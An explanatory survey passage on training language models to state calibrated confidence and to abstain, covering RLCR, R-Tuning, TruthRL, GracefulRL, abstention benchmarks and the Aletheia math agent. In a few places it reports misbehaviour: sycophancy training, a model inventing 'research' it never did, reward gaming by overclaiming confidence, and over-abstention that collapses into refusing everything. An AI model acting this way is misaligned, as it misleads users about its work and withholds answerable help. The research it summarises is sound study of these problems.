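In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers. Prompts suggested a false answer to a trivia question, and the model earned a point for agreeing and lost one for disagreeing. Words such as "definitely" earned up to half a point more. Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no suggested answers. Its calibration error was 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the original model and 9.9 for one trained on correct trivia answers. A difference this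 small would often arise by chance (p = 0.38), so despite the title, the experiment found no clear loss of calibration.

The experiment doesn't show that calibration is robust either. Before training, the model corrected the false answer in two of the three prompts checked, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect of the training, which lasted only 750 steps. The experiment also measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the options A to D, which can differ from the confidence it would state in words. And the model had never been trained for calibration, so the experiment couldn't test whether such training would be undone. A direct test would take a model trained with RLCR, reward it for agreeing with users, and then check its stated confidence again.

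Adjusting a model's probabilities after training can correct some of its miscalibration. Sahoo fitted a formula for this adjustment on 200 questions with known answers, and the sycophancy-trained model's calibration error on the remaining 800 fell from 10.7 points to 4.2. Fitting the formula required an answer key. Sahoo also proposes adding a penalty to future training, equal to the absolute difference between confidence and correctness. As explained earlier, this penalty isn't proper, because it would push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

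### What does the number measure?

A stated confidence of 30% could reflect self-knowledge, meaning that the model has some sign of whether its own answer is right. It could also be a learned guess that answers to this kind of question are usually wrong. The reward is the same either way, because it depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. In the HotpotQA training, for instance, someone who knew nothing about the model could read the paragraphs, see that a necessary fact was missing, and lower the confidence.

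Some of the evidence supports the learned-guess explanation. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model answered only 12% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 34 points, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it answered 91% correctly and had an error of 30 points, mostly from underconfidence. In both cases, its stated numbers were too close to the middle. A model would make these errors if it had learned what success rates to expect from its training questions and adjusted too little to new ones. It could answer a little under half of the training questions.

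The written analyses can also give the wrong reason for the doubt. One mathematics problem asks how many different films five friends watched. A model trained with RLCR corrected its count for films that all five had seen but not for those shared by smaller groups, so it answered 71 instead of 63. Its stated confidence of 0.6 was usefully low, but its analysis attributed the doubt to ambiguous wording in the problem and did not mention the missing subtraction.

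But the model's stated confidence also depends on the particular solution, not just the question. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model solve the same question 16 times, and its confidence varied more between these solutions than between 16 analyses of a single solution. If it had judged only the difficulty of the question, changing the solution should have made no difference. They also used the confidences to weight a vote among several sampled answers, and the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority. A difficulty rating would give every answer to a question the same weight and leave the result unchanged. This matters for self-training, which often has to choose between attempts at the same problem. Using confidence to make that choice is also safer than using it as the reward, because a model rewarded for confidence can get more reward simply by claiming to be sure.

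The model sometimes comments on its answer rather than on the question. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name, wrote that the person was not well known in the field, and stated a confidence of 25%. The correctness-only model gave a different wrong name with a confidence of 100%.

A model still doesn't need special access to itself to judge a particular answer, because another reader could examine the same text. Damani and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether an answer was right. Some read solutions from the correctness-only model, and others read RLCR's solutions and analyses with the stated confidence removed. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of predictor did about equally well, and the analyses helped only smaller predictors. So a large enough reader can find most of the useful signs in the solution itself. However, the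 7-billion-parameter predictors started from the same base model as the one they judged, so they may have shared its knowledge and gaps.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. On TriviaQA the probe's calibration error was also about 2 points. They take this to support the view that a model's internal state carries information about whether its statements are true, and that training teaches the model to put this information into words. But the activations also represent the question, so the probe could be detecting how hard the question is. The probe's error rose to 21 points on the medical questions, compared with 11 for the model's stated confidence, and to 48 on CommonsenseQA.

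These results are consistent with the model having learned to judge the question and its written attempt together, which is more than rating difficulty but may be less than self-knowledge. Comparing models could help to show how much the stated confidence depends on the question and how much on the model. If one model's confidence predicted another model's successes as well as its own, it would mostly reflect the questions. If it predicted its own successes better, even when both models were equally accurate overall, it would have to reflect something about that model.

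## Training a model to say "I don't know"

When a model states its confidence, someone else still has to decide whether its answer is good enough to use. Developers can also train the model to make that decision itself, answering some questions and replying "I don't know" to the rest. A model can lower its error rate just by declining more questions, so the training has to teach it which ones to decline.

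### Learning from labelled examples

Early methods trained models to imitate examples. In 2024, Hanning Zhang and co-authors introduced R-Tuning, which first tests a model on questions with known answers. The questions it gets right become examples of answering, and those it gets wrong become examples of admitting uncertainty. The model then learns to reproduce these examples.

The examples reflect the limits of one model's knowledge at one time. They don't suit a model with different knowledge, and they go out of date as training changes the original model. A model trained on them also has to infer what the declined questions have in common, and it may learn a rule that fails on other subjects.

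In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) measured how well R-Tuning generalizes to new questions. They trained two small models on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
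| Llama3-8B, before | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, after | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.1% | 51.7% | 27.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 31.8% | 15.1% | 4.5% | 19.9% |

On the three datasets outside the training domain, the models lost between about 60% and 85% of their correct answers. An and Xu were comparing R-Tuning with a method of their own, but *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger loss with its own version of R-Tuning. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of grade-school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83% solved with prompting alone.

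Imitation may be part of the problem. An and Xu also tested imitation and reinforcement learning on the same training data, which marked a question as unknown when the model's sampled answers disagreed. Llama3-8B answered 24% of TriviaQA questions correctly after imitation and 47% after reinforcement learning. The difference was much smaller on Natural Questions, where it answered 9% and 13% correctly.

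### A reward for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without labels for what the model knows. The verifier sorts each attempt into right, wrong or abstained. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. As with the benchmark penalties discussed earlier, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p that the answer is right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

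Some researchers instead give 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with c between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining when p exceeds c.

The two rules agree when c = λ/(1 + λ). Adding λ to each reward in the first rule gives 1 + λ, λ and 0, and dividing these by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. The added constant has no effect in the usual training methods, which sample a group of attempts at the same question and compare each reward with the group's average. The division changes only the size of the training steps. A penalty of λ = 1 corresponds to c = 0.5, λ = 4 to c = 0.8 and λ = 10 to c ≈ 0.91.

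Here p is the model's chance of success at that point in training. If the model learns to solve a question it used to get wrong, answering becomes the better choice without anyone changing a label.

### What TruthRL changed

Wei and colleagues set λ to 1 in their method, TruthRL. They trained two small models on factual questions from the CRAG dataset, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the results on CRAG for Llama3.1-8B with documents. The right-or-wrong reward gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

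| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL halved the errors but lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. On a harder subset of questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

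The gain in right answers over the untrained model depended on having the documents. Averaged over CRAG and three other datasets, training raised Llama's share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% with documents but lowered it slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, without them. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B's share also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Errors fell sharply in every case.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

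| Reward for abstaining | Answer when p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of right ones, so only about 13% of the withheld answers would have been right. Raising it from 50% to 75% removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones, so about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right. These estimates come from comparing separately trained models, but they suggest that the reward changed which answers the models withheld roughly as expected from the thresholds.

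Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judged the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same scoring TruthRL uses in training. Based on the figures in the table, the 0.5 reward would be better for a user who subtracts more than about 1.7 points for a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding R-Tuning's kind of label to TruthRL. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. Abstaining on these questions earned a reward of 1. On CRAG, the margin of right over wrong answers fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suspect that the labels became outdated as the model learned, though they did not test this by refreshing the labels during training.

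Another criticism is that fixed rewards ignore differences within each outcome. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CalibraRL* that Llama3-8B gave many wrong answers with high confidence, measured by the probabilities of the words it wrote. The model also abstained on some questions that it usually got right when it answered. Their method therefore penalizes confident errors more and makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other attempts in the same group. If five other attempts contain one right answer and four wrong ones, the reward for abstaining is about 0.39 under their default settings. If four are right and one is wrong, it is about −0.39.

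The method recalculates this evidence during training, so it stays current. Comparing rewards with the group average already has some of the same effect, though. In TruthRL, an abstention scores above the average in a group of mostly wrong answers and below it in a group of mostly right ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their method lowered calibration error by an average of 31% across two models and three datasets.

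### Reinforced Hesitation and the choice of penalty

TruthRL's main results use one penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested whether instructions alone would be enough by telling eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even at the highest penalty, and were wrong more than 10% of the time.

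The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty for errors, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The models trained with penalties abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones.

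On difficult problems from the MATH dataset, the same approach gave Qwen3.5-4B a more gradual trade-off. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while the model still solved 87.6% of the problems. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Roughly three quarters of the answers it withheld would have been right. That is a large loss, but with a penalty of 10, abstaining has the higher expected reward unless an answer is more than 91% likely to be right.

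A single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated did less well than the separate models. Its behaviour changed in the right direction, but only weakly.

The models in these experiments could sometimes solve a puzzle after first abstaining on it. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the model trained with a penalty of 1 to try again after each abstention, its accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. "I don't know" often reflected one line of reasoning, which another attempt could replace. When they instead passed each puzzle that drew an abstention to a model trained with a lower penalty, accuracy reached 88.1% with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

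### Abstention collapse

When trained with a penalty of 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything, which earns 0. Training had failed to find a better policy, even though one existed under this severe penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earned an average of 0.559 when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20.

This failure is called *abstention collapse*. It can also occur when abstaining earns much less. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied it in a small maze game where an agent can reach a distant goal or retreat to a nearby safe square. The goal earns 1, the safe square earns c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. Every maze has a solution. With c at 0.3 or higher, a standard training method soon produced agents that always retreated. With c at 0.1, the agents stopped retreating and made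 many errors. Only c = 0.2, close to the agent's initial success rate, preserved some of both behaviours, but progress soon stalled there too.

Collapse begins when abstaining earns more reward than trying, as it does if c is 0.5 and the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Training then makes the model abstain more often, which gives it fewer chances to learn from success. It might eventually have learned to succeed 80% of the time, but it can stop trying before it gets there.

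Once a model almost always abstains, standard training has little force to bring it back. Training follows the *gradient*, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would most improve an objective. Here the objective is the average reward:

P(success) + c × P(abstention)

Arora and colleagues prove that the objective's gradient shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each outcome. If c is 0.5 and the model abstains 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time, the objective's slope with respect to the success score is only about 0.0005, because the rarity of success scales down the effect of changing that score.

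The remedy is a method called GracefulRL, which uses a weighted sum of two logarithms:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

"No error" covers both success and abstention. The slope of log x is 1/x, which grows as x shrinks and cancels the small probability. In the same example, the slope with respect to the success score is about 0.5, a thousand times larger. The first term keeps success from becoming negligible. The second rewards the model for avoiding errors, and a larger c gives this term more weight.

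### One batch, worked through

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts, giving each a weight that makes similar attempts more or less likely. Suppose c is 0.5 and a model's eight attempts at a question produce one success, three abstentions and four errors.

Suppose eight attempts produce one success, three abstentions and four errors, and c is 0.5. The standard method gives the success a reward of 1, each abstention 0.5 and each error 0. It then weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward, which is 2.5/8 = 0.3125. GracefulRL instead divides 1 − c equally among the successes and c equally among all attempts without an error. The success gets 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, each abstention gets 0.5/4 = 0.125 and each error gets 0. GracefulRL then subtracts the average, 0.125, from each reward.

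| Outcome | Attempts | Standard weight of each | GracefulRL weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.69 | +0.5 |
| Abstention | 3 | +0.19 | 0 |
| Error | 4 | −0.31 | −0.125 |

Under the standard method, the weights sum to +0.56 for the three abstentions and −0.56 for the five answers, so the model learns to answer less often. Under GracefulRL, the weights for the five answers sum to zero, so the model keeps answering as often as before, but right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely.

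GracefulRL therefore changes the goal of training as well as the strength of the gradient. Suppose a model can't improve its chance p of being right on a question and can only choose how often to answer. When p is above c, both objectives are highest if the model always answers. When p is below c, the average reward is highest if the model never answers, but GracefulRL's objective is highest if it answers a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With p at 0.2 and c at 0.5, that fraction is 5/8, as in the batch. These extra attempts give the model practice, but they leave some errors that the original reward would discourage.

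The proof that GracefulRL's gradient doesn't vanish applies to the exact gradient, not to estimates from a few attempts. If all eight attempts are abstentions, every weight is zero under both methods. If there are seven abstentions and one success, the success gets a weight of +0.44 under both. This suggests that GracefulRL works largely by preventing collapse and may not rescue a model that has already collapsed. In the maze game with c at 0.8, GracefulRL collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but retained some success with 64.

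### What GracefulRL achieved

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with known answers. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8), with an added sentence specifying the level. In a separate run at c = 0.4, the smaller model learned to abstain on every training problem when trained with a standard method. With GracefulRL, it ended with 21% success and 58% abstention.

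In the most striking result, moving the larger model from the least to the most cautious instruction on AIME, an American mathematics contest, cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%. Success fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so almost all of the answers withheld would have been wrong.

Under the cautious setting, the model still answered more often than its reward justified. With c = 0, it was wrong on 79.1% of the problems, so it solved at most 20.9%. Under the cautious setting, it therefore solved at most 17.8%, so at most two thirds of its answers were right. With c at 0.8, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Under that reward, the model would average at most 0.76 on AIME, while always abstaining would score 0.8. The extra attempts that the objective favours may explain part of this.

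The written reasoning often included a reason for abstaining. On a probability problem, the model worked out that the product of two whole numbers had to be 5/3, recognised that this was impossible, and abstained. That was an accurate report of a failed attempt. On a problem about coins, it wrote "Upon researching, I find" before giving an incorrect rule, although it had no way to do research. It then abstained, citing the time allowed and a need for better tools. Abstaining was reasonable, but the model had partly invented its account of the work.

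Arora and colleagues also tested the larger model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, the test of unanswerable questions. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.590. This suggests that the behaviour transferred beyond mathematics to some extent, but the comparison favours GracefulRL because its prompts used the same wording as its training. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score roughly 0.62 on the pooled questions. The published scores are averages over datasets, so they aren't directly comparable with that figure, but 0.677 is probably not far above what a model that always abstained would score.

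Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to play Minesweeper, a game in which a bad move can't be undone. The model had to uncover all the safe squares on a small board within a limited number of turns. Uncovering them all counted as success, hitting a mine as an error, and running out of turns without hitting a mine as the fallback, the equivalent of abstaining.

| Training | Success | Error |
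|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Standard method, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With c at 0.5, GracefulRL increased success and reduced errors. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward. In this game, though, the fallback is to play safely, so a model can run out of turns without ever reporting that it is stuck.

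That distinction matters for agents that write software or carry out long tasks, which might need to undo their changes and tell the user that they failed. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long agentic tasks because they lacked the computing power. They also note that the right fallback differs between tasks and can be hard to specify. They studied only training on fresh attempts from the current model, and their language models had at most 4 billion parameters.

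### Training the model or selecting its answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests prompting, reinforcement learning and answer selection with Qwen3-14B. Its score gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the probability of being right, p, exceeds τ. This is the same three-way rule with every reward lowered by τ.

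For selection, the original model gave one answer to each question. The simple filter used P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer was right, adjusted on 500 questions with known answers. The *selector* was a separate version of the same model, trained on 8,000 sampled answers, each marked right or wrong. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, and its reinforcement learning row shows the highest-scoring of four variants.

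| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adjusted P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Always abstain | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. This advantage appeared in all three training runs. It remained after a person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that the automatic grading had marked 40 correct answers wrong.

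Prompting clearly did worst, but the results don't show that selection is better than reinforcement learning in general. Terven and colleagues did not plan a statistical test between the two, and they trained the selector on 2,000 questions but the reinforcement learning models on only 504. The reinforcement learning results also varied so much between runs that none of the planned comparisons between variants was conclusive. The selector was faster to train, taking about 40 minutes per run compared with about two hours for reinforcement learning.

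The training method may also have limited reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the other attempts in a group from each attempt's reward, much like the standard methods that collapsed in Arora's experiments. Terven's models didn't collapse, but the paper points out a related weakness. If every attempt in a group gives an answer instead of abstaining, changing τ shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average removes the shift. The model then learns nothing from that group about when to abstain.

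Other comparisons favour training the answering model. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more right answers at a given error rate than RLCR, the calibration method from the previous section, with a cut-off on stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues found that Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors carried a penalty. But RLCR changes the answering model too. In Arora's experiments, RLCR's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then fell while its calibration kept improving, so part of its disadvantage may have come from worse answers. Terven's selector couldn't cause that problem because it left the answering model unchanged. Neither team compared GracefulRL with a trained selector.

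Selection that filters only the final answer comes too late if an agent has already taken a harmful action. In Minesweeper, the model has to decide before each move whether to take the risk.

The selector also did not work well on a new dataset, NQ-Open. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model's P(True) did, but its average score was slightly below that of always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had adjusted its probabilities on TriviaQA and did not readjust them for NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it accepted were right.

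## What abstention does to reliability

A model that sometimes declines to answer can be measured by its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and its *precision*, the share of those answers that are right. Multiplying the two gives its *accuracy*, the share of all questions it gets right. A model with 80% coverage and 75% precision has 60% accuracy. It answers another 20% of the questions wrongly and declines the remaining 20%.

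Suppose a well-calibrated model faces 100 questions. Its confidence is 90% on 40 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 30. The rows of the table differ only in how confident the model must be before it answers. The score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

| Answers when confidence is | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
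| Anything | 100% | 57% | 57% | 43% | +14 |
| At least 60% | 70% | 77% | 54% | 16% | +38 |
| At least 90% | 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% | +32 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show the error rate or the score. The first row has the best accuracy, but the last has the lowest error rate and the middle one has the highest score. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the last row would have the highest score, with +24 compared with +6 for the middle row and −72 for the first.

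### Better judgement or fewer answers?

A model's error rate falls when it answers fewer questions, even if it declines at random. If the model in the example answered 40 questions chosen at random, it would get about 23 right and 17 wrong. Its error rate would drop from 43% to 17%, but its precision would stay at 57%. When it answers the 40 questions it is most confident about, it makes only 4 errors. The difference comes from *discrimination*, the ability to tell the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

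A *coverage-error curve* distinguishes better discrimination from greater caution. To draw one, an evaluator ranks a model's answers from most to least confident, then plots the share of answers that are wrong at each level of coverage. In the example, 10% of answers are wrong at 40% coverage, 23% at 70% and 43% at 100%. Declining at random would give a flat line at 43%. A perfect ranking would give no errors up to 57% coverage and 19% at 70%. A stricter threshold moves the model to another point on the same curve. Better discrimination lowers the curve, and more knowledge also lowers its right-hand end, where the model answers everything.

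The three TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining form a rough curve of this kind, with 32% of answers wrong at 85% coverage, 26% at 76% and 24% at 66%. On AIME, almost all the answers withheld in GracefulRL would have been wrong, which implies a much steeper curve.

Published results often give only one point per model, but even that can rule out random declining. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how well models can describe people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of them correctly. Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. If Gemma had declined at random until its coverage matched Llama's, it would have described only about 27% of the entities correctly. Llama's advantage could be partly knowledge and partly discrimination, because it might have got some of the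 declined questions right, although *KGHaluBench* treats the two models as equally knowledgeable.

### Frontier models on tests that score abstention

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its first version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the net score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model scores 0 if it declines every question, or if it answers every question and gets half of them right.

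The company also publishes each model's accuracy and its *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. Any two of net score, accuracy and hallucination rate are enough to work out how often a model tried to answer. In April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it answered 37% of the questions wrong and attempted 94% of them.

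The next table applies this method to the April results on the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and the early November results on v1.1, which launched in October 2026. The calculated figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded, and they leave out partly correct answers.

| Model | Version | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Precision | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
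| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 94% | 57% | 37% | 61% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 65% | 46% | 20% | 70% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 77% | 55% | 22% | 71% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 68% | 22% | 76% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 63% | 59% | 5% | 93% | 54 |

The two versions aren't directly comparable, since the new one has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, but progress has still been fast. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models tested in late 2025 scored above zero, and the best scored 13.

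That model was Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 20 points higher, although Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 55%, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's share of wrong answers was therefore about 20 percentage points lower. Declining that many more questions at random would have lowered accuracy by about 12 points, so most of the improvement must have come from better discrimination or from new knowledge that made up for the correct answers it withheld.

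Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are harder to compare because Fable got about 9 more questions in 100 right and about 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, Carbon is better for users who subtract more than about half a point for a wrong answer, and Fable is better for users who subtract less. These figures don't show which model has the better coverage-error curve. Fable would match Carbon if it dropped its 27 least certain answers in every 100 questions and about 17 of them were wrong. Testing that would require Fable's confidence in each answer.

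The hallucination rate is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that were wrong. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, an Italian article on GPT-5.5, reported a rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, but about 39% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. In the November results, the lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was outside the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

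Abstention now also affects a general ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight and one minus the hallucination rate a further 5%. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest, answering one more raises its score on average only if the answer has more than about a 56% chance of being right. This is the kind of change to mainstream scoring that Kalai and colleagues called for, although the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

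The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA lowered Gemini 3 Pro's coverage from about 99% to 70% and raised its precision from about 72% to 87%.

### Aletheia on First Proof

Abstention is central to the design of Aletheia, the Google DeepMind mathematics agent. Aletheia generates a proof, checks it with a verifier and revises it, and it can return nothing if no proof passes. Experts have little time to check proofs, so Feng and colleagues built it this way. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable.

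In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues shared ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026). AI developers had about a week to attempt them before the proofs came out. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this first round as an informal experiment and says the organisers didn't grade the solutions. The verdicts on Aletheia come from mathematicians whom Google's team consulted, some of them partly affiliated with Google.

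The team ran two versions of the agent, each on a different Gemini model. Both offered proofs for the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Version B wrote a proof for problem 3, one of those four, but a final check rejected it. The last column of the table shows how many experts accepted the version the team preferred.

| Problem | Version A | Version B | Experts accepting |
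|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the problem | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, but disputed | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |

"Correct" here means publishable after minor revisions. The two experts who rejected the proof of problem 8 thought it too sketchy to count as complete, but none of the seven found an error in it. The written account mentions only three experts for problems 2 and 5, who were also unanimous.

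By majority verdict, Aletheia solved all six problems it answered. But this overstates the agent's own precision, because the researchers used their own expertise to choose between its two versions. Of the twelve proofs, nine were correct, counting the disputed one, for a precision of 75%. Someone who ran only version A would have received two incorrect proofs out of six.

The flawed proof of problem 7 shows how an error can get past this kind of filter. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error highly concealed and notes that counterexamples are hard to find online. Before testing whether a separate checking agent could find the error, the researchers cut the second half of the proof and added an assumption that specialists usually leave unstated. Otherwise the agent could easily have focused on a less important fault.

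Problem 7 also took Aletheia roughly ten times as much computation as earlier problems, partly because it needed more rounds with the verifier. Repeated rounds can correct mistakes, but they also give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong proof. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 wrong proofs is 64%.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same ten problems and published an attempt at every one. It reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five attempts, at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Several other attempts were still under review. A later overview, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical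 Research* (2026), also puts the number correct at about five for OpenAI and six for Aletheia.

The two efforts followed different rules. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts. Still, the two efforts produced similar numbers of correct proofs. Nearly all of Aletheia's six preferred proofs were correct, but only about half of OpenAI's ten were, so readers of OpenAI's proofs had more work to do to find out which to trust. Abstaining may also have lost Aletheia some correct proofs, since it returned nothing for problems 4 and 6, which OpenAI's model probably solved.

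### The same habit on the Erdős problems

Two months earlier, an older version of Aletheia had declined far more often and been far less reliable. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on all 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, which collects the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent returned 212 solutions as potentially correct, a coverage of 30%, compared with 60% on First Proof. Humans then graded them.

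| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid proof, but of an unintended problem | 50 |
| Right as intended | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 solutions that the graders could judge, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5%, or 13, answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Among those 13, Aletheia fully solved two problems for which the team knew of no earlier solution, and it solved parts of three more. It independently found an existing proof for another three and located a published solution for the other five.

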